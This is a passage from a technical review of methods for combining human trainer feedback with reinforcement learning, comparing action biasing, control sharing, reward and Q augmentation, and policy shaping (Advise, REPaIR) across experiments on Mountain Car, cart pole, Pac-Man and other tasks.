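Without a trainer, SARSA(λ) earned the most reward over 500 episodes when all its Q-values started at 0. That start is optimistic for Mountain Car, where every step before the goal gives a reward of −1. With a trainer model, almost every method did better when Q-values started pessimistically at about −120, roughly the lowest total reward a good policy would get from any position.

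Knox and Stone found an explanation by following the Q-values step by step through the first few episodes. Q-values that start out optimistic can only fall. An agent that follows the trainer model's advice therefore lowers its estimates for the recommended actions, while untried actions keep their high values. The agent can learn that those actions are worse only by trying them, but the trainer model steers it away from them.

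In the corridor, an agent with starting values of 20 had the same problem after perfect advice. The table compares starting values of 20 and 5 for a trainer model that makes every choice for a while and then stops.

| Starting Q-values | Trainer model's choice in B | "Finish" | "Back" | Agent's choice afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | finish | falls to 10 | stays at 20 | back |
| 5 | finish | rises to 10 | stays at 5 | finish |
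| 5 | back | stays at 5 | falls towards 0 | finish |

When the values start at 5, good advice raises the value of the recommended action and bad advice lowers it, because 5 lies between the 0 an agent earns by circling and the 10 it earns by finishing. Similarly, a starting value of −120 is pessimistic for a good Mountain Car policy but optimistic for a bad one. To choose such a value, a designer has to know roughly what good performance is worth before the agent has learned the task. Knox and Stone knew this because they had already seen good policies for Mountain Car.

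### Four methods on two tasks

In 2012, Knox and Stone tested the four successful methods again, on Mountain Car and on a second task, cart pole, in which the agent earns +1 for every step it keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. For Mountain Car, they rebuilt the two trainer models from the original recordings. *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Knox and Stone, 2011), an earlier version of the study, reports that the rebuilt models performed slightly better than the originals. For cart pole, one of the two researchers trained the model.

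Each method ran at least 40 times on Mountain Car. A method again counted as fully successful if it beat both SARSA(λ) and the trainer model, over the whole run and at its end.

| Method | Mountain Car | Cart pole |
|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | full success | full success |
| Control sharing | full success | full success |
| Q augmentation | beat SARSA(λ) on both measures, but the trainer models only at the end | full success, but significantly worse than the two methods above |
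| Reward augmentation | beat SARSA(λ) on both measures, but the trainer models only at the end | no significant difference from SARSA(λ) |

These results are for the best β that Knox and Stone found for each method. Because a designer with a new task may not be able to test many values, Knox and Stone also compared how each method did at its worst β, how wide its range of useful values was and whether any value worked on both tasks. The order was the same. Action biasing and control sharing did best, with no clear winner between them, followed by Q augmentation and then reward augmentation.

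Knox and Stone conclude that a method does better the more directly it affects the choice of action, and worse the more it affects the updates to Q. Action biasing and control sharing guide exploration directly. Reward augmentation does so only indirectly, by changing the values the agent learns, even though researchers usually justify added rewards as a way to guide exploration. Q augmentation affects both the choice of action and the updates, and its results fell in between.

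The ranking held on both tasks, but it rests on only three trainer models. Repeating a method 40 times with the same model measures variation from chance in the agent's learning, not variation between trainers. None of the models came from a poor trainer, so the experiments show which methods make good use of good advice. They provide little evidence on whether an agent would still find the task optimum with a trainer who is systematically wrong, as in the corridor.

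The two tasks are also alike in having a few continuous variables, a handful of actions and a reward at nearly every step. In 2010, Knox and Stone expected a trainer to help most in tasks where the agent must explore for a long time before receiving any informative reward, but they did not test a task with a single distant reward like the corridor's. They used SARSA(λ) throughout, so the results do not show whether Q-learning, which is less sensitive to interference with its choices, would give the same ranking.

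### Why Q augmentation fell behind

Of the four methods, only Q augmentation with a fixed β keeps the task's best policy without fading the trainer's influence, yet it did worse than annealed action biasing. Keeping the best policy does not guarantee fast learning, and the experiments measured reward over at most 500 episodes. Knox and Stone attribute the worse performance to Q augmentation interfering with the updates. The equivalence with starting values suggests how this interference could slow an agent down.

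When Q-values are stored in a table, Q augmentation only changes their starting values, which experience soon overwrites. At a learning rate of 0.1, a tenth of a starting value is left after 22 updates. Under action biasing, the trainer's influence depends on the schedule for β. If β shrinks by 2% per episode, it falls to a tenth of its initial value after 114 episodes, however often the agent has tried the action.

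Strong advice can also spread to the wrong actions. Suppose the corridor's trainer correctly approves of "forward", with βĤ(A,forward) = 20, and has no opinion about anything else. All Q-values start at 0, and the agent learns by SARSA with a learning rate of 0.1. In its first episode, it goes forward, back, forward again and then finishes.

| Method | Value of "finish" after one try | Value of "back" after one try |
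|---|---|---|
| Q augmentation | 1 | 1.62 |
| Action biasing | 1 | 0 |

Under Q augmentation, "back" looks better because it leads to A, where the trainer's approval has made "forward" look very valuable. Without exploration, the agent would circle about 200 times before the inflated values fell far enough for it to choose "finish". Under action biasing, the trainer's approval never enters the values, so the agent finishes on its next visit to B. The designer could avoid the problem with a smaller β, but that would also weaken the advice.

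The guarantee may not apply to these experiments, because the equivalence behind it assumes a finite number of states, and both tasks have continuous states. In cart pole, Knox and Stone's trainer model predicted each signal from the most similar past examples, while Q was a weighted sum of smooth features. That sum may not be able to cancel abrupt changes in the trainer model's predictions, and any mismatch remains while β stays fixed.

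Knox and Stone annealed β for action biasing but held it constant for Q augmentation, so their comparison changed both the method and the β schedule. They did not test action biasing with a fixed β, which would have shown how much of its advantage came from annealing.

### Training while the agent learns

In all these experiments, the trainer had left before the agent started to learn from the task reward. If a trainer can step in at any time, annealing is a problem because β may already be close to 0 when they do. Raising β everywhere would not help, because it would increase the trainer model's influence in states where the trainer has never seen the agent act.

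Knox and Stone solved this with a recency trace, which records where training has recently taken place. The agent describes its situation by features scaled between 0 and 1, such as how close the car is to each of several points on the track. Each feature fᵢ has a trace eᵢ, also between 0 and 1. On every step during training, the agent updates each trace to

eᵢ ← min(1, eᵢ + a fᵢ)

where a sets how fast the trace grows. On every step without training, it multiplies all the traces by a number slightly below 1. The influence weight in the current situation is

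β = c (e₁f₁ + e₂f₂ + …) / (f₁ + f₂ + …)

so β is an average of the traces, weighted by how active each feature is and multiplied by a constant c.

Suppose there are four features, a is 0.2 as in the experiments, and all the traces start at 0. If the trainer watches the agent for five steps in a place where the features are (1, 0.5, 0, 0), the traces also become (1, 0.5, 0, 0).

| Place | Features | Weighted average of traces | β for c = 100 |
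|---|---|---|---|
| where training took place | (1, 0.5, 0, 0) | 1.25/1.5 = 0.83 | 83 |
| nearby | (0, 1, 0.5, 0) | 0.5/1.5 = 0.33 | 33 |
| far away | (0, 0, 0.5, 1) | 0 | 0 |

Knox and Stone used c = 100 for action biasing in Mountain Car and c = 2 for control sharing. With c = 2, β would be 1.67 where training took place, 0.67 nearby and 0 far away. Since the probability cannot exceed 1, the trainer model would make every decision where training took place, two-thirds of those nearby and none of those far away.

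The trace also prevents the agent from acting on the trainer model's guesses about states where the trainer hasn't watched it. If the corridor's trainer had watched the agent only in A, and the model wrongly generalised that going back from B was good, β in B would still be 0. But the same rule discards correct generalisations. The traces also fade in every state while nobody is training, so advice about a rarely visited state may expire before the agent can use it.

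Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, tested an earlier version of the trace in the larger of the two studies. Two of the researchers trained agents for ten episodes, starting after 0, 20 or 60 episodes of unaided learning. They ran 120 sessions, half with action biasing and half with reward augmentation. Action biasing performed significantly better than SARSA(λ) alone at all three starting times, though the advantage at 60 episodes was less certain after they allowed for differences in the car's starting positions.

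Reward augmentation also helped at first, but performance collapsed within 50 episodes after training ended and took about another 100 to recover. Knox and colleagues attribute the delayed collapse to an agent that learns from R + βĤ gradually adding predicted future approval to the value of each action, whereas action biasing counts only the approval predicted for the next action. With a discount factor of 1 and a c of 10 for reward augmentation, predicted approval could outweigh the penalty for each step and make a loop worthwhile, although they do not say that the agents were circling.

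The published average for reward augmentation excludes one session in which the trainer could not get the agent to the goal within 2,500 steps, so it makes the method look slightly better than it was. Knox's dissertation, *Learning from human-generated reward*, later linked the success of training to how positive people's rewards are and how heavily the agent discounts the future. It also described a problem of "positive circuits".

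The same experiment gives some evidence about flawed advice. A few sessions produced trainer models that an agent could follow exactly and still never reach the goal from certain starting positions. The table shows average reward per episode, grouped by whether an agent following the trainer model would always reach the goal.

| Method | Trainer model | Training from the start | After 20 episodes | After 60 episodes |
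|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | reaches the goal | −98 | −102 | −104 |
| Action biasing | sometimes loops forever | −99 | −103 | −103 |
| Reward augmentation | reaches the goal | −138 | −141 | −131 |
| Reward augmentation | sometimes loops forever | −137 | −162 | −135 |

With action biasing, the agents did equally well whether or not the model could loop, as one would expect from a method that learns its values from the task's reward alone. However, the models were still good from most starting positions and came from trainers who knew the task well.

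The 2012 study used the trace with action biasing and control sharing on both tasks. One of the researchers trained the agents, starting either from the first episode or after 20 or 25 episodes of unaided learning. A training session could not be reused for other settings, so Knox and Stone ran each condition only three times. Both methods beat SARSA(λ) in every condition, earning almost twice as much reward even where the gap was smallest. But the sample was too small to show statistical significance, and a researcher who knows how the agent learns is probably a better trainer than most people.

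Agents trained from the first episode earned the most reward over the whole run. Knox and Stone also tested whether a trainer who arrives late should keep an agent that has already learned on its own or start again with a new one. They compared the agents over the same number of episodes, counted from the start of training. The agents with earlier experience did better in three of four comparisons and about equally well in the fourth, even though they received fewer episodes of training. Knox and Stone call this conclusive, which is too strong for three runs per condition.

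### Setting the weight by agreement

The recency trace measures where the trainer has been active, but not whether they were right. *Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Interaction with Non-expert Humans in Agent Domains* (Sridharan, 2011) instead bases the trainer's weight on how often the trainer agreed with what the agent had learned. The agent keeps several of its best policies so far and counts how often each one would choose the same action as a policy based on the trainer's signals. The weight is the average agreement, with higher-scoring policies counting for more. If one policy scores 100 and agrees 80% of the time, and another scores 50 and agrees 40% of the time, the weight is (100 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.4)/150 = 0.67.

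Sridharan tested this on Tetris and on keepaway, a simulated football exercise in which three players try to keep the ball from two opponents in a 20-metre square. Four people with little knowledge of either task gave the feedback. In keepaway they responded at most twice per episode, and about one signal in ten was deliberately wrong. Over 20 trials, the players kept the ball significantly longer on average with feedback than with SARSA(λ) alone. The gain was largest when the agent spread the credit for each signal over several recent actions.

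The keepaway results show that sparse and partly wrong feedback can help. Sridharan did not compare the agreement rule with annealing there, so the results do not show that the rule was responsible. He did compare them in Tetris, where the agent cleared significantly more lines with the agreement rule. The Tetris learner searched directly for good policies, so the result may not carry over to agents that learn Q-values.

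The rule also doesn't guarantee that the trainer's influence will end. Suppose the corridor's trainer is right in A but wrongly approves of "back" in B, with a bias of 5 before weighting. An agent that has learned the task perfectly agrees with the trainer in one of the two states, so the weight is 0.5. The remaining bias of 2.5 is still larger than the gap of 1.9, so the agent keeps going back. The rule also halves the weight of the trainer's correct advice in A. Because the rule averages agreement over the whole task, it can't distinguish the two states. A trace of the trainer's mistakes in each state could distinguish them.

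### Letting the agent choose the method

In 2018, Yu and colleagues let the agent choose one of the four methods at the start of each episode, favouring those that have recently earned more task reward. After the episode, the agent adjusts its rating of every method in proportion to how likely that method would have been to take the same actions, so it can learn something about methods it did not use.

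Ten volunteers each trained agents five times on a small version of Pac-Man and on cart pole. In Pac-Man, the agent that chose among the methods did best, and action biasing and control sharing did better than the two methods that change rewards or values. This matches the 2012 ranking with more trainers. The agent picked action biasing most often while learning. In cart pole, every method was only slightly better than ordinary Q-learning, and the agent picked them about equally often. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the mistakes people make in a task that demands constant attention.

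The experiments also used simulated trainers that gave the right answer with a chosen probability. In Pac-Man, the volunteers' agents did better than those with a simulated trainer whose advice came from an optimal policy. The simulated trainer marked all but one way of winning as wrong, while the volunteers approved of several.

In cart pole, frequent mistakes reversed the ranking. When the simulated trainer responded at every step and was right half the time, no better than chance with two actions, control sharing never converged and the other three methods did far worse than Q-learning. When the trainer was right 51% of the time, reward augmentation did slightly better than Q-learning. Yu and colleagues conclude that action biasing and control sharing are far worse than the other two methods when the trainer is error-prone. However, when they made the signals ten times larger, even a few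 mistakes badly hurt reward augmentation and Q augmentation.

Yu and colleagues' comparison has important differences from Knox and Stone's. They lowered the weight for Q augmentation too, which removes its guarantee. In the simulations, they gave that method access to the optimal Q-values, while the others received only the recommended action. Their agents also used each signal directly instead of learning a trainer model.

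That last difference may explain much of the reversal. With signals of +10 and −10 and a trainer who is right 51% of the time, the correct action receives an average signal of 0.51 × 10 − 0.49 × 10 = +0.2, and the wrong one receives −0.2. Reward augmentation averages many signals into the Q-values, so even this small difference favours the correct action. Action biasing without a trainer model responds to one signal at a time, so the agent chooses wrongly on 49% of its steps while the bias is strong. A trainer model would average the contradictory signals before they affected the agent's choices.

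## Treating right and wrong labels as evidence about the best action

All the methods so far require someone to choose how strongly the trainer influences the agent, usually by trial and error. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) introduced an algorithm called Advise, in which the trainer labels the agent's actions "right" or "wrong" and the agent treats each label as evidence about which action is best. Advise derives the trainer's influence from how often those labels are correct.

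### From labels to probabilities

Advise has one setting, the consistency C, which is the assumed probability that a label is correct. Suppose a trainer has labelled an action "right" u times and "wrong" v times. If the action is best, the probability of those labels is proportional to C^u (1−C)^v. If it isn't, the probability is proportional to C^v (1−C)^u. Advise treats both cases as equally likely beforehand, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the action is best is

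C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1−C)^Δ)

where Δ = u − v is the net number of "right" labels. With C at 0.7, one net label gives a probability of 0.70, two give 0.84 and three give 0.93. Six "right" and four "wrong" labels count the same as two "right" labels alone.

This form allows several actions in a state to be good. In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues used a second form, which assumes that each state has only one best action and that the trainer knows which it is. Approval of one action is then also evidence against the others:

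π_F(a) ∝ C^Δ(a) (1−C)^(sum of Δ for the other actions)

Dividing every action's weight by (1−C) raised to the sum of all the Δs keeps the weights in the same proportions and simplifies the formula to π_F(a) ∝ (C/(1−C))^Δ(a). Each net "right" label therefore multiplies an action's weight by C/(1−C), which is 7/3 when C is 0.7. When C is 0.5, the factor is 1 and labels have no effect, and when C is below 0.5, a "right" label lowers the action's weight.

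The agent multiplies these probabilities by the learner's own, π_R(a), and rescales the products so they add up to 1. Griffith and colleagues' learner used Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a probability distribution for each Q-value instead of a single estimate. To find π_R, it repeatedly drew a value from each action's distribution and counted how often each action had the highest value.

Multiplying is the right way to combine the two sources if they are independent once we know which action is best. Independence can fail when a trainer judges actions by their results. A lucky outcome after a bad move raises both the learner's estimate and the trainer's opinion of that move, so the product counts the same luck twice. The formula for labels also assumes that each label is right or wrong independently of the others, with the same C in every state. Griffith and colleagues assume a trainer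 who knows the right answer but whose labels are sometimes corrupted before they reach the agent.

### How Advise relates to action biasing

Suppose the learner chooses actions by softmax with temperature τ, so that π_R(a) is proportional to e^(Q(a)/τ). The product of the two policies is then proportional to

e^([Q(a) + τ ln(C/(1−C)) Δ(a)]/τ)

This is softmax action biasing with a bonus of τ ln(C/(1−C)) for each net label. With C at 0.7 and τ at 1.5, the bonus is 1.27. In the corridor, "finish" leads "back" by 1.9, so one mistaken "right" for "back" leaves "finish" ahead, but two add 2.54 and put "back" ahead.

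In the form that allows several good actions, however, an unlabelled action has a probability of 0.5. The probability can never exceed 1, so approval can at most double an action's weight. Criticism can shrink the weight by any factor, because it can push the probability towards 0. The table shows how often an agent with accurate Q-values finishes on a visit to B.

| Mistaken labels | One best action, either mistake | Several good actions, "right" for "back" | Several good actions, "wrong" for "finish" |
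|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| 1 | 60% | 72% | 68% |
| 2 | 39% | 68% | 52% |
| 5 | 5% | 64% | 9% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 64% | 0.1% |

With the second form, a trainer who praises too freely can therefore do only limited harm in the corridor, but a trainer who keeps criticising the correct action can still stop the agent from finishing.

The equivalence helps settle an objection from a NeurIPS reviewer of *Policy Shaping*. According to the comments on the paper's NeurIPS page, the reviewer argued that Advise still converts labels into values because it counts them. Griffith and colleagues replied that the count never enters the learner's Q-values. That is true, but action biasing also keeps the labels out of the Q-values. For a softmax learner, the single-best-action form of Advise is a kind of action biasing, so the reviewer was right about the form of the method.

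With ordinary action biasing, the designer has to decide how many points of task reward an approval is worth. With Advise, the size of this bonus follows from τ, which the learner already has, and C, which the designer can estimate by checking a sample of labels.

Bayesian Q-learning makes the difference larger, because the learner's probabilities become more extreme as it gains experience. Two mistaken labels are enough to reverse its choice when it is 78% sure that "finish" is best, but nine are needed when it is 99.9% sure. A softmax learner at a fixed temperature stays at 78% no matter how often it has tried both actions. But Griffith and colleagues found that Bayesian Q-learning becomes confident too quickly, and they had to tune an extra exploration setting by hand for each game.

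### Multiplying policies and taking turns

Control sharing also combines two policies, but it uses only one at a time. The difference matters when the trainer and the learner know different things. Suppose an agent reaches a junction with three exits. The learner has almost ruled out turning right, and the trainer's labels have almost ruled out going straight.

| | Left | Straight on | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
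| Learner | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| Trainer's labels | 49% | 2% | 49% |
| Product | 92% | 4% | 4% |
| Each in control half the time | 49% | 25.5% | 25.5% |

The product identifies the left-hand exit, which neither source could do alone. Griffith and colleagues make this point against control sharing, and add that it would hold even if the designer matched the switching probability exactly to each policy's reliability.

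Reviewers also objected that multiplying gives both sources equal weight, even when one is less reliable. The authors replied, convincingly, that a source with little information assigns nearly equal probabilities to the actions, so multiplying by them changes little. The danger is a source that is confident and wrong, because it can rule out the correct action. After ten mistaken labels, the agent in the table above finishes on fewer than one visit in a thousand. Under control sharing with p at 0.5, the learner would still make half the choices.

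### Results with simulated trainers

Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with action biasing, control sharing and reward augmentation on two small games. Pac-Man used a five-by-five grid, where the agent had to eat two food pellets while avoiding a ghost. Frogger used a four-by-four grid, where the agent had to cross a road with two cars and two water hazards. The agent gained 500 points for winning and lost 500 for losing.

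A program simulated the trainer, using a person's list of the best action in each state. Where several actions were equally good, the researchers subtracted 10 from the task reward of all but one, to satisfy the assumption that each state had a single best action. They varied C and L, the probability that the simulated trainer responded to an action.

The scores below are the gain in total reward over 300 episodes compared with Bayesian Q-learning alone, as a fraction of the maximum possible reward. A negative score means the trainer made the agent worse.

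| Game | L | C | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Pac-Man | 1.0 | 0.55 | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
| Pac-Man | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Pac-Man | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| Frogger | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Frogger | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0 |
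| Frogger | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Frogger | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The published table swaps the inconsistent trainer's values of L and C with the infrequent trainer's, apparently by mistake. The arrangement here matches the table's column headings, the learning curves and the text. The text also cites the −2.87 column as the most extreme harm from reduced consistency, and a trainer who is right barely more than half the time could easily do that much damage when in control.

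Advise was never clearly worse than learning without a trainer. In Pac-Man, when the trainer responded half the time and was right 80% of the time, action biasing did better than Advise, and reward augmentation did too, by a smaller margin. Griffith and colleagues suggest that the labels were frequent enough that action biasing's excessive influence pushed the agent towards the goal without trapping it in loops. Action biasing also did slightly better than Advise with the inconsistent trainer in Frogger, but the difference was well within the variation between runs.

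The comparison favours Advise because it received the true value of C, whereas the researchers tuned the other methods for a perfect trainer and kept those settings throughout. They argue that knowing C would not have helped them choose the settings, but the softmax equivalence suggests that it could have, at least for action biasing. Larger bonuses for action biasing worked well with the trainer who was right 80% of the time, but in Pac-Man with the trainer who was right 55% of the time, the best bonus was 0, which means ignoring the labels.

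Reward augmentation caused loops, as it often does. In Frogger, the researchers had to keep the reward for a "right" label at 1, because larger rewards could make the agent loop endlessly. In Pac-Man, the agent moved back and forth between two neighbouring squares until the ghost drove it away.

In a larger version of Frogger, with 33,360 states, Advise still sped up learning, while the other three methods had almost no effect. Unlike Advise, those methods reduce their influence on a schedule that has to be adjusted. The schedule suited the smaller game, so their influence was gone before the agent had learned much of the larger one.

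### When people gave the labels

*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, by Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, tested the method with 26 volunteers in 2015. Each volunteer watched five-minute videos of Pac-Man games and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Pac-Man paused after every move, so it was clear which action each label referred to. All the volunteers judged the same moves, and Q-learning agents then used each completed set of labels from the start of training. The researchers set C to 0.7 and τ to 1.5, and used the form that allows several good actions.

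They compared the volunteers with a simulated trainer based on a policy that always won. The scores are averages over the agent's first 1,000 games on each of two boards.

| Source of labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated trainer | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means approval | 447 | 371 |
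| People told that silence means disapproval | 459 | 410 |

The volunteers beat the simulated trainer on both boards, the opposite of what Cederborg and colleagues had expected. Examining the labels, they found that the simulated trainer marked winning moves as bad if they differed from its own policy's choice, whereas a person could approve of several good strategies. Yu and colleagues' volunteers later beat a simulated trainer in Pac-Man for the same reason.

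The published margins of error are too narrow because 30 training runs with the same person's labels are counted as 30 independent results. But even if each volunteer counts as a single result, the standard error on the second board is about 11 points, well below the 41-point lead. The scores measure how quickly the agents learned, since Q-learning eventually found an optimal policy on both boards with or without a trainer.

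On average, the volunteers gave no label for 30% of the moves. An agent can ignore silence, as Knox and Stone's trainer model does, or treat it as approval or disapproval. Treating silence as approval worked best, even for volunteers who had been told that the agent would take it as disapproval. This result may be due more to the videos than to the volunteers. The experimenters had played the games in the videos, and their moves were better than random. An agent that treated every move in the videos as good also did better than one that treated every move as bad.

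### Repeated mistakes and old labels

Advise only affects which actions the agent chooses, so Q-learning can still find the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action. But the agent's behaviour can stay wrong for a long time, because labels influence its choices more as they accumulate.

Accumulating labels helps if the trainer's mistakes are independent. If a trainer who is right 80% of the time labels the best action ten times, on average eight labels will be "right" and two "wrong", a net count of six. With C at 0.8, this multiplies the action's weight by 4⁶, or about 4,000. A trainer who is always right in 80% of states and always wrong in the rest would also have a measured C of 0.8, but ten of their labels on a wrong action in one of the bad states would multiply its weight by about a million. At a temperature of 1.5, an agent in B would then finish about once in 300,000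 visits. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that a person who misjudges a move once may well misjudge it again.

Griffith and colleagues tested what happens when the agent assumes the wrong value of C, but only with a trainer whose mistakes were independent. The trainer responded half the time and was right 80% of the time. When the agent assumed a C of 0.55, it learned little faster than without a trainer. When it assumed a C of 1, it learned faster than with the correct value of 0.8, probably because the majority is usually right when labels are frequent. After five labels from this trainer, the majority is right 94% of the time.

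After a single label, though, the agent would be wrong one time in five, and if labels are rare, a correction may take a long time to arrive. Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can lead to a suboptimal policy in such cases, but they still recommend the closest overestimate. In the corridor at a temperature of 1.5, any C above 0.78 lets one mistaken label outweigh the gap in B.

Labels in Advise also never expire, so an old one keeps its full weight until the trainer gives an opposite one. As Bahrpeyma notes, trainers judge an action relative to how well the agent currently behaves, so they can praise an action early in training and criticise the same action later. A NeurIPS reviewer gave the example of a trainer who teaches a rat to pull a chain by rewarding it first for approaching the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. Griffith and colleagues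 replied that early labels guide exploration and that the learned policy should produce the right behaviour once the feedback subsides. But the early labels still count, so this works only if the learner becomes confident enough to outweigh them.

With softmax, the designer can reduce the labels' influence by lowering the temperature τ, because the bonus for each label is proportional to τ. With C at 0.7, two mistaken labels for "back" no longer outweigh the gap once τ falls below 1.12, and five no longer outweigh it once τ falls below 0.45. This is another way to anneal the labels' influence, but it also reduces exploration, so an agent that has hardly tried "finish" may not benefit.

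### Estimating how reliable the trainer is

Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, extended Advise so that the agent estimates C while it learns. If an action has h⁺ "right" and h⁻ "wrong" labels, and the agent currently believes with probability P that the action is best, the expected share of correct labels is

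C = [P h⁺ + (1−P) h⁻] / (h⁺ + h⁻)

Suppose the trainer has labelled the action "back" in state B as "right" three times and "wrong" once, and the learner gives that action a 10% chance of being best. The estimate of C is then (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1)/4 = 0.3. The agent uses the new C to revise P and repeats the calculation. Finally, it averages the estimates over the states and actions it encounters, giving more weight to those with more labels and larger Q-values.

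Yamagata and colleagues tested this in Pac-Man with eight simulated trainers whose true consistency, C, ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. The agent's estimates of C converged to the true values, and it learned faster than with Q-learning alone or with C fixed at 0.8. Fixing C at 0.8 severely harmed performance when a trainer's true consistency was very different. When the agent estimated C, a trainer with a C of 0.2 was about as useful as one with 0.8, because the agent learned to treat that trainer's labels as evidence for the opposite.

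This method estimates the trainer's accuracy from the learner's own beliefs about which action is best. If the corridor agent mistakenly gives "back" a 90% chance of being best, a trainer who correctly criticises that action appears to be right only 10% of the time. The agent would then treat correct labels as evidence for the wrong action until experience corrected its beliefs. Like Sridharan's agreement rule, the method also averages over states, so it can't identify where a trainer is right or wrong. Yamagata and colleagues suggest making separate estimates for different groups of states in future work.

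In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz address this kind of mistake with REPaIR, a method that checks each label against the task reward of whole episodes. For every combination of state, action and label, the agent remembers the highest total reward of any episode in which it occurred. It rescales these remembered totals so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The rescaled value is the agent's trust in a positive label, and 1 minus that value is its trust in a negative one. The agent keeps labels with high trust, reverses those with very low trust and discards the rest.

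In a simulated task, the agent had to place four objects in one bin and two in another. The trainer was consistently right in some states and wrong in all the others. The researchers compared REPaIR combined with policy shaping at a C of 0.8 against policy shaping alone at ten values of C.

| States with correct labels | REPaIR better | No clear difference | REPaIR worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 of 10 | 1 | 4 |
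| 20% | 6 of 10 | 4 | 0 |
| 40% | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 5 of 10 | 2 | 3 |
| 80% | 5 of 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 100% | 6 of 10 | 1 | 3 |

REPaIR is therefore most useful when the designer has little idea how good the trainer is. A well-chosen fixed C could still do better at most levels of label accuracy, and REPaIR beat ordinary Q-learning only when at least 60% of states had correct labels. With perfect labels, action biasing did worse with REPaIR than with six of the ten fixed bias settings. In another test, a physical robot learned to grasp a cup using labels from a camera whose view the arm sometimes blocked. REPaIR had the highest average, but with five runs per method the differences were not significant.

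The check depends on whether the task reward is correct and how it treats delay. REPaIR adds up rewards without discounting, so every corridor episode that ends with "finish" earns 10, even if it includes a detour. If the agent goes back once and later finishes, it will fully trust praise for "back". Kessler Faulkner and colleagues' own tasks subtracted 1 point for most steps, which lowers the total for a detour.

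### Letting the task reward set the weight

Three years before Advise, Judah, Roy and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Via Practice and Critique Advice*, avoided estimating the trainer's reliability at all. Their agent alternates between practising on its own and showing the user a recording of its behaviour. The user can scroll through the recording and mark any available action as good or bad, including actions the agent did not take. The agent then looks for the policy that maximises

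λ × (estimated task reward) − (1−λ) × (disagreement with the user)

The method tries 11 values of λ from 0 to 1, runs the resulting policies and keeps the one that earns the most task reward. Since the policy at λ = 1 ignores the user, an agent with enough practice can reject bad advice completely.

The measure of disagreement allows for several good actions because, for each state, it depends on the probability that the policy picks any action the user considers good. Judah and colleagues assumed that the user's marks were correct and that an unmarked action had an even chance of being good. Under these assumptions, the agent minimises disagreement by maximising the sum of ln(1 + g − b) over the marked states, where g is the policy's probability of choosing an action marked good and b is its probability of choosing one marked bad.

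If a user wrongly marks "back" in B as good, this term is at most ln 2, or 0.69, while finishing at once is worth 10. With λ at 0.4 or more, the best policy for the combined objective still finishes every time. At lower values of λ, it sometimes goes back and earns less, which should be visible in the trial runs.

Judah and colleagues tested the system in Wargus, a strategy game, where the agent controlled five soldiers against five opponents. They first used the labels from four users, the best and the worst on each of two maps, and varied the amount of practice. A positive score means a win.

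| User | Labels | Labels alone | Labels and 100 practice episodes | Practice alone, 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1, first user | 33 | 160 | 161 | −79 |
| Map 1, second user | 115 | −96 | 93 | −79 |
| Map 2, first user | 36 | 21 | 88 | −34 |
| Map 2, second user | 91 | 64 | 119 | −34 |

Practice let the agent learn a winning policy even from the worst set of labels, and it did not worsen the results with the best set. The number of labels did not reliably predict how useful they were, since one user's 33 labels produced the highest score.

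When ten people trained the agent live, however, the combined system did worse than one that learned from labels alone. Six people reached a score of 50 with the combined system, compared with nine using labels alone, even though they had twice as long with the former. They had to wait three to seven minutes for each practice session, and most gave only about half as many labels. Some were frustrated that the agent seemed to ignore their earlier criticism after practising. The practice sessions were also shorter than the system would normally use, so the agent had little experience to use in choosing λ.

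### Advice that overrides the learner

Krening and Feigh (2019), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, responded to that frustration with the opposite approach. Their agent immediately obeys spoken instructions such as "left" and keeps following each one for a set number of steps, as a pushed object keeps moving until friction stops it. It also remembers which instruction it followed in each state and repeats that action whenever it returns there, unless a new instruction replaces it. In all other states, the agent uses Bayesian Q-learning.

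By design, the agent follows a person's advice even when another choice would earn more task reward. In a simulated rescue, two instructions produced the shortest route, which took 10 steps and earned 102 points. Four instructions produced a route that avoided radiation, took 12 steps and earned 100 points. Krening and Feigh count the second result as a success because the agent did what its adviser wanted. But the method treats a mistake the same way as a preference. If someone tells the corridor agent to go back from B, it will do so on every visit until they correct it, so it won't learn what "finish" is worth.

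In simulation, this agent learned faster with advice on 20% of steps than a policy-shaping agent did with labels on 98%. Krening and Feigh describe the input as equivalent, but an instruction names the right action before the agent moves, while the label "wrong" rules out only one of four directions afterward.

They also asked 24 people to train both agents. The participants gave about the same number of inputs to each, but the agent that followed instructions earned more reward, needed less training time and caused less frustration. The instruction-following agent only had to recognise four words, whereas the policy-shaping agent had to work out from free speech whether a comment was positive or negative, so misunderstood comments may explain some of its disadvantage.

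## Combining the signals in deep reinforcement learning

The corridor needs only four Q-values, one for each action in each state. An agent that sees its task through a camera may never see the same image twice, so it cannot keep separate Q-values for each one. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network that takes in the image and estimates the value of each action. The best-known version is the deep Q-network (DQN), which follows the same update rule as Q-learning.

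### What changes when networks replace tables

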